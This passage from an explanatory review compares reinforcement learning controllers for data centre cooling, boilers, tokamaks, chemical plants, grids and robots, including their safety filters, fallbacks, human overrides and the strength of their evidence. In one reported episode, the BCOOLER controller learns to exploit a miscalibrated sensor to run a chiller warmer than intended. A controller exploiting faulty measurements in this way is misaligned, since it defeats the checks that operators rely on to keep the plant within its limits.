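To test whether the experimentation was necessary, Lazic and colleagues trained a second model on a week of logs from the existing PID controllers. It had 56 times as much data as the first model, but under comparable conditions it cost 7 per cent more to run and strayed further from its targets. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship from the logs without learning what the fans and valves did. A third model, trained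 on three hours of data in which the program always took the action that looked best at the time, cost 27 per cent more to run than the first. Each model controlled the floor for about a day.

Cooling also cost less with the first model than with the PID controllers, by 6 per cent with the same temperature targets and by about 9 per cent with direct control of the air reaching the servers. The PID controllers were still cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the water was cool. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the saving precisely would require longer experiments.

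The safety measures were simple. The engineers limited the range of each fan and valve, and the program incurred a penalty when the temperature strayed from its target. A range that is safe for one fan may be unsafe if every fan runs at its minimum at once. This was unlikely with dozens of units moving independently, but the limits alone didn't rule it out. The experiment is good evidence that a few hours of careful testing can be more useful than a much longer log. It is weaker evidence about safety, since it took place on one floor and lasted only days.

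### Daily retraining in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of a controller that kept learning in service. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, on two plants that chill water for air conditioning. One plant serves a university campus, and the other serves a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

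The controller, called BCOOLER, chooses 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It generates about 100,000 combinations that satisfy 59 limits on the commands themselves. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that have to stay within limits over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER keeps a combination only if

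average prediction + standard deviation across the networks ≤ limit

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. The action passes if their predictions differ by 0.5°F but fails if they differ by 1°F. CAPSULE's safety margin left out this disagreement.

BCOOLER usually takes the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it replaces the penalty with a bonus so that it tries promising but unfamiliar actions. The networks retrain daily, so new data can change the policy from one day to the next.

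The engineers first tried to learn from the old rule-based controller's logs, and ran into the coverage problem. A network trained on these logs could predict energy use well while ignoring the actions. Ordinary error measures didn't reveal this, so the engineers wrote dozens of tests based on their knowledge of the equipment. For example, when little cooling is needed, the predicted energy use should fall if one of two chillers switches off. They also cut the number of inputs, but the networks still mispredicted the effect of some pumps. In the end, they discarded the old logs and trained only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, even though the logs held about ten times as much data.

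Because BCOOLER kept learning while in service, it could also cope with faulty sensors. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor that determined whether the plant met its 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy, but it made the policy depend on the fault. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit, until the networks had learned the new relationship. Luo and colleagues observed sudden jumps when sensors were recalibrated, so this danger is realistic. It would last longer for a frozen policy than for one that retrains daily.

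BCOOLER's policy had several safeguards. The building's management system could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment. Control returned automatically to the old rules if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no action that passed its checks. The engineers could also switch BCOOLER off, and a person at Trane had to switch it back on.

BCOOLER was guaranteed to meet only the 59 limits on commands. It met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some of these measurement limits were too strict for either controller to meet, and the engineers relaxed them after talking to Trane. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and the limits sometimes contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action.

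The savings were 13 per cent in the mixed-use building and 9 per cent on the campus. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site, left out the two hours after each switch, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also improved the old rules beforehand. This method is much better than a before-and-after comparison. However, the tests ran between the hot and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* rightly treats the results as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

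### Data centres that learned offline

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach in a Chinese data centre that serves a large video-sharing website, training their policy only on logs. The logs covered about 20 months in one server room and 15 in another. At one sample every five minutes, they contained 180,000 and 140,000 samples, whereas standard benchmarks often have a million for much simpler tasks.

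To get more out of this data, they built some physics into the model. Each sensor is linked to the cooling units near it, so the network doesn't have to learn the layout of the room. The model also predicts both the change from the present state to the next and the change back again, and training penalises any mismatch. If the forward prediction is a rise of 0.3°C, the backward one should be a fall of 0.3°C. The policy is then penalised for straying from the logged actions and for choosing actions on which the two predictions disagree. It can therefore depart from the operators' habits where the two predictions at least agree.

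The policy sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units every five minutes. The data centre's operator first let it control four units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. PID controllers ran the units that the policy did not yet control. Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit over more than 2,000 hours in 2024.

For 2,000 hours without a violation, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that violations occur in less than 0.15 per cent of hours, which still allows up to about 13 hours with violations a year. The calculation also treats all the hours as alike, although PID controllers were running most of the units during some of them.

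The reported saving of 14 to 21 per cent is a reduction in the electricity used by the air-cooling units as a share of the servers' electricity. In the best run this share fell from 4.32 to 3.40 per cent, which is about 4 kW in a room whose servers draw more than 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly further, but the measure excludes the chillers that cool the water. Zhan and colleagues expect the chillers' extra electricity use to be marginal. The 21 per cent figure also compares one day of the learned policy in November with less than eight hours of PID control in May. In a fairer test, each controller ran four units for two weeks in the summer, and the learned policy used less energy at every level of server load.

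The researchers could not try rival methods in the production rooms, so they built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads, under a stricter limit of 22°C. Conservative Q-learning used little energy but let the air get too warm. The new method stayed within the limit throughout and was the most efficient. The company that hosted the experiments helped fund the work, and some of its staff are among the authors.

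Zhan and colleagues argue that letting a policy learn on a real cooling system is nearly impossible. The two Google projects are counterexamples, but both had conditions that this data centre might not have. One allowed random settings for three hours, and the other tolerated small violations.

Meta trains its cooling policy in a physics simulator instead of relying on logs alone. The policy starts from recorded conditions, tries different airflows in the simulator and learns to copy the ones that score best. The simulator can also supply weather and server loads that the data centre has never had. Since 2021 the policy has set the airflow directly in a pilot region, while the building management system handles temperature and humidity. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in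 water, with temperatures always within specification. These are Meta's own figures, and it does not describe how it matched the periods it compared. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other data centres.

### Advice for coal-fired boilers

A boiler is harder to model than a server room, and errors are more dangerous. The policy in *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore only recommended settings to the operators of four Chinese coal-fired power stations, who kept control of the plant. A screen shows each setting's current and recommended values side by side and marks differences in red or yellow.

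The policy learned from one to two years of records covering more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls. The team also used the records to train a simulator, a neural network that follows the boiler's sequence from grinding the coal through burning it to making steam.

A policy can exploit errors in such a simulator, so DeepThermal checks each simulated step in two ways. It adds small random errors to the inputs, and if the prediction changes a lot, it discards the step. It then scores how closely the step resembles the real records. If the score p falls below a threshold l, the reward shrinks to

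r / (1 + κ(l − p))

The benchmark tests use κ = 5, so a step that falls short of the threshold by 0.2 earns half its reward. Offline training includes the safety limits on pressure, temperature and power output as a cost budget with a Lagrange multiplier.

Operators followed the recommendations in tests, most of which lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. At the Nanning station, the largest increases in combustion efficiency were 0.31 to 0.52 percentage points, depending on the load. At Langfang, they were 0.51 to 0.65 points. An increase of half a point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

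These numbers compare the efficiency at the start of a test with the highest value reached afterwards. Even if efficiency only fluctuated at random, the highest value in an hour would almost always be above the starting one. Other measurements suggest that part of the gain was real. In one Langfang test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. But nobody ran the old and new settings on alternate days, so the size of the lasting gain is uncertain.

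The tests also give little evidence about whether the policy would be safe on its own, because every recommendation went through a person who could ignore any that looked wrong. The designers plan to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment wears, which fits the release cycle for frozen controllers.

### Fusion machines

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained neural networks to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Engineers normally design several controllers for this job and rework them whenever physicists want a new plasma shape.

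The policies learned entirely in a physics simulator. During training, the team varied uncertain properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance, so that each policy had to work across a range of conditions. The simulation ended with a penalty if a policy entered a region where the team knew the simulator was unreliable, or if it exceeded an operating limit such as the maximum coil current, so the policies learned to avoid both.

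In each experiment, a conventional controller forms the plasma and hands over control to the network at a fixed moment. The network then issues 10,000 commands a second, and its weights stay fixed after training. Over 0.9 seconds in the main test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's boundary. The target accuracies were 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. The team also produced several unusual plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

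One shape was so unstable that an uncorrected vertical movement would have grown 2.7-fold in about 0.7 milliseconds, which is enough time for seven commands. A person couldn't intervene in that time, and a learning algorithm could hardly collect enough data to correct itself. The experiments are strong evidence that a frozen network can transfer from a good simulator to a fast, unstable plant, but they can't establish long-term reliability because each run lasted about a second.

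Later work has moved to other machines and harder problems:

- Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked on instabilities that can break up the plasma's magnetic structure.
- *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy for the American tokamak DIII-D that also learned in a simulator and takes raw magnetic measurements as its input.
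- Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, studied how to shut a plasma down safely.
- *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the approach to the plasma's vertical position.

Physics simulators are less reliable at predicting how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead learned a model of this variation from about 16,000 past DIII-D experiments. The experiments span more than a decade, but each lasted only four to five seconds, so they contain about 20 hours of plasma in total. The team then trained a policy in simulations that used 25 versions of the model, so that it had to work with all of them.

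Physicists had reconstructed the historical records after each experiment, and these records are smoother than the measurements available while the plasma is burning. A model trained directly on the noisy live signals didn't work, so the team trained a separate network to turn the clean records into realistic live signals and gave the policy only those signals as input.

The plasma-control policy can also adapt without learning in service. A recurrent network summarises the plasma's recent history, and the policy uses this summary along with the latest measurements. It can therefore give different commands to two plasmas that have the same current measurements but different histories. The weights stay fixed, so engineers still have one function to test, although they must test it on whole histories instead of single states. For the water tank, a frozen policy like this could detect that the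 valve was removing less water than usual and open it earlier, provided its training had included clogged valves.

The policy ran on DIII-D, and Sonker and colleagues report that it was feasible there under difficult conditions. Their claim of a substantial improvement in tracking is based on simulation.

### Chemical plants and power grids

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in March 2022 that a reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column for 35 days without interruption. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. Operators had previously worked its valves by hand. The controller was trained in a simulator before taking over. ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa has since announced other sites, including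 a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

Thirty-five days is longer than most published tests, and permanent adoption suggests that the customer was satisfied. But the figures come from the vendor and its customer, and a 40 per cent saving over manual control doesn't show how the controller would compare with a well-tuned model predictive controller.

The best-known tests for power grids are the L2RPN ("Learning to Run a Power Network") competitions, which the French grid operator RTE organises with partners. Competing programs reroute power in a simulated grid to prevent overloaded lines from causing a blackout. One edition also scored them on warning a human operator of trouble in advance, treating the program as an assistant to the person in charge. Because a simulated blackout does no damage, the competitions test the algorithms but don't show what failures a live grid could tolerate.

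### Robots with a person ready to step in

Online learning has advanced most where failures do little damage. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced HIL-SERL, a method that trains a robot arm on the real task in about one to two and a half hours. A person watches and takes over when the arm is about to make a mistake, and the correction is added to the training data. The arms learned precise jobs, such as inserting computer parts and fitting a belt around pulleys, and succeeded almost every time.

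The person acts as the safety filter, without a model of the robot or a proof of safety. This works because the arm moves slowly enough for someone to react, and a missed insertion only means another attempt. On a boiler, a person may not recognise a bad action until its effects appear much later.

### How far the cases can be compared

Nearly all of these results come from the people who built the controller or the company that runs it. A company has little reason to publish a trial that saved nothing or that operators stopped early. The published savings are probably higher than a new project should expect, and failures are probably underreported. Luo and colleagues are unusually open about faulty sensors, contradictory limits and times when the controller lost permission to run. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments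 has not kept up with the algorithms.

The percentages also have different baselines. Google compared its system with past performance, Luo and colleagues with improved rules used on alternate days, and Yokogawa with manual control.

None of the live plants relied on a cost budget alone while the policy was learning. DeepThermal used one only in offline training, and BCOOLER tolerated small violations but also had command limits and a fallback. The online cases give some support to learning behind a filter, although none reports a filter with a proof that covers the plant's behaviour. The table lists the view each case comes closest to supporting.

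| Case | How the policy learned | What stood behind it | Run and reported result | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Plant data, still growing in service | Local limit check, old rules, operators | Nine months; saving rose from 12% to about 30% | Online behind a filter, without a proof |
| Google server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Three hours of live tests, then selective updates | Limits on fans and valves | About a day per model; cost 6–9% lower | Online within fixed action limits |
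| Two commercial buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Logs at first, then its own live data, retrained daily | Command limits, old rules, operators | Three months each, on alternate days; 9% and 13% less energy | Online behind a partly guaranteed filter |
| Chinese data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | 15–20 months of logs | PID control of the remaining units in early tests | Over 2,000 hours; 14–21% less air-side energy, no violations observed | Offline and frozen |
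| Meta data centres (Meta) | Physics simulator and past conditions | Building management system for temperature and humidity | Pilot since 2021; 20% less fan energy | Offline |
| Coal-fired power stations (DeepThermal) | One to two years of logs and a learned simulator | Operators, who carry out every action | Tests of one to two hours; peak gains of 0.31–0.65 points | Offline and frozen, as advice |
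| TCV tokamak (Degrave and colleagues) | Physics simulator | Conventional controller until the handover | About a second per run; errors well within target | Offline and frozen |
| DIII-D tokamak (Sonker and colleagues) | Model learned from about 16,000 past experiments | Existing plasma control system | Experiments lasting seconds; feasible on the machine | Offline and frozen, with a memory |
| Distillation column (Yokogawa) | Simulator | Plant operators | 35 days, then permanent use; 40% less steam, by the companies' figures | Offline |
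| Simulated grids (L2RPN) | Simulator | Not needed in simulation | Competitions only | None for live plants |
| Robot arms (HIL-SERL) | One to two and a half hours of live trials | A person ready to take over | Almost every attempt succeeded | Online, where failure is cheap |
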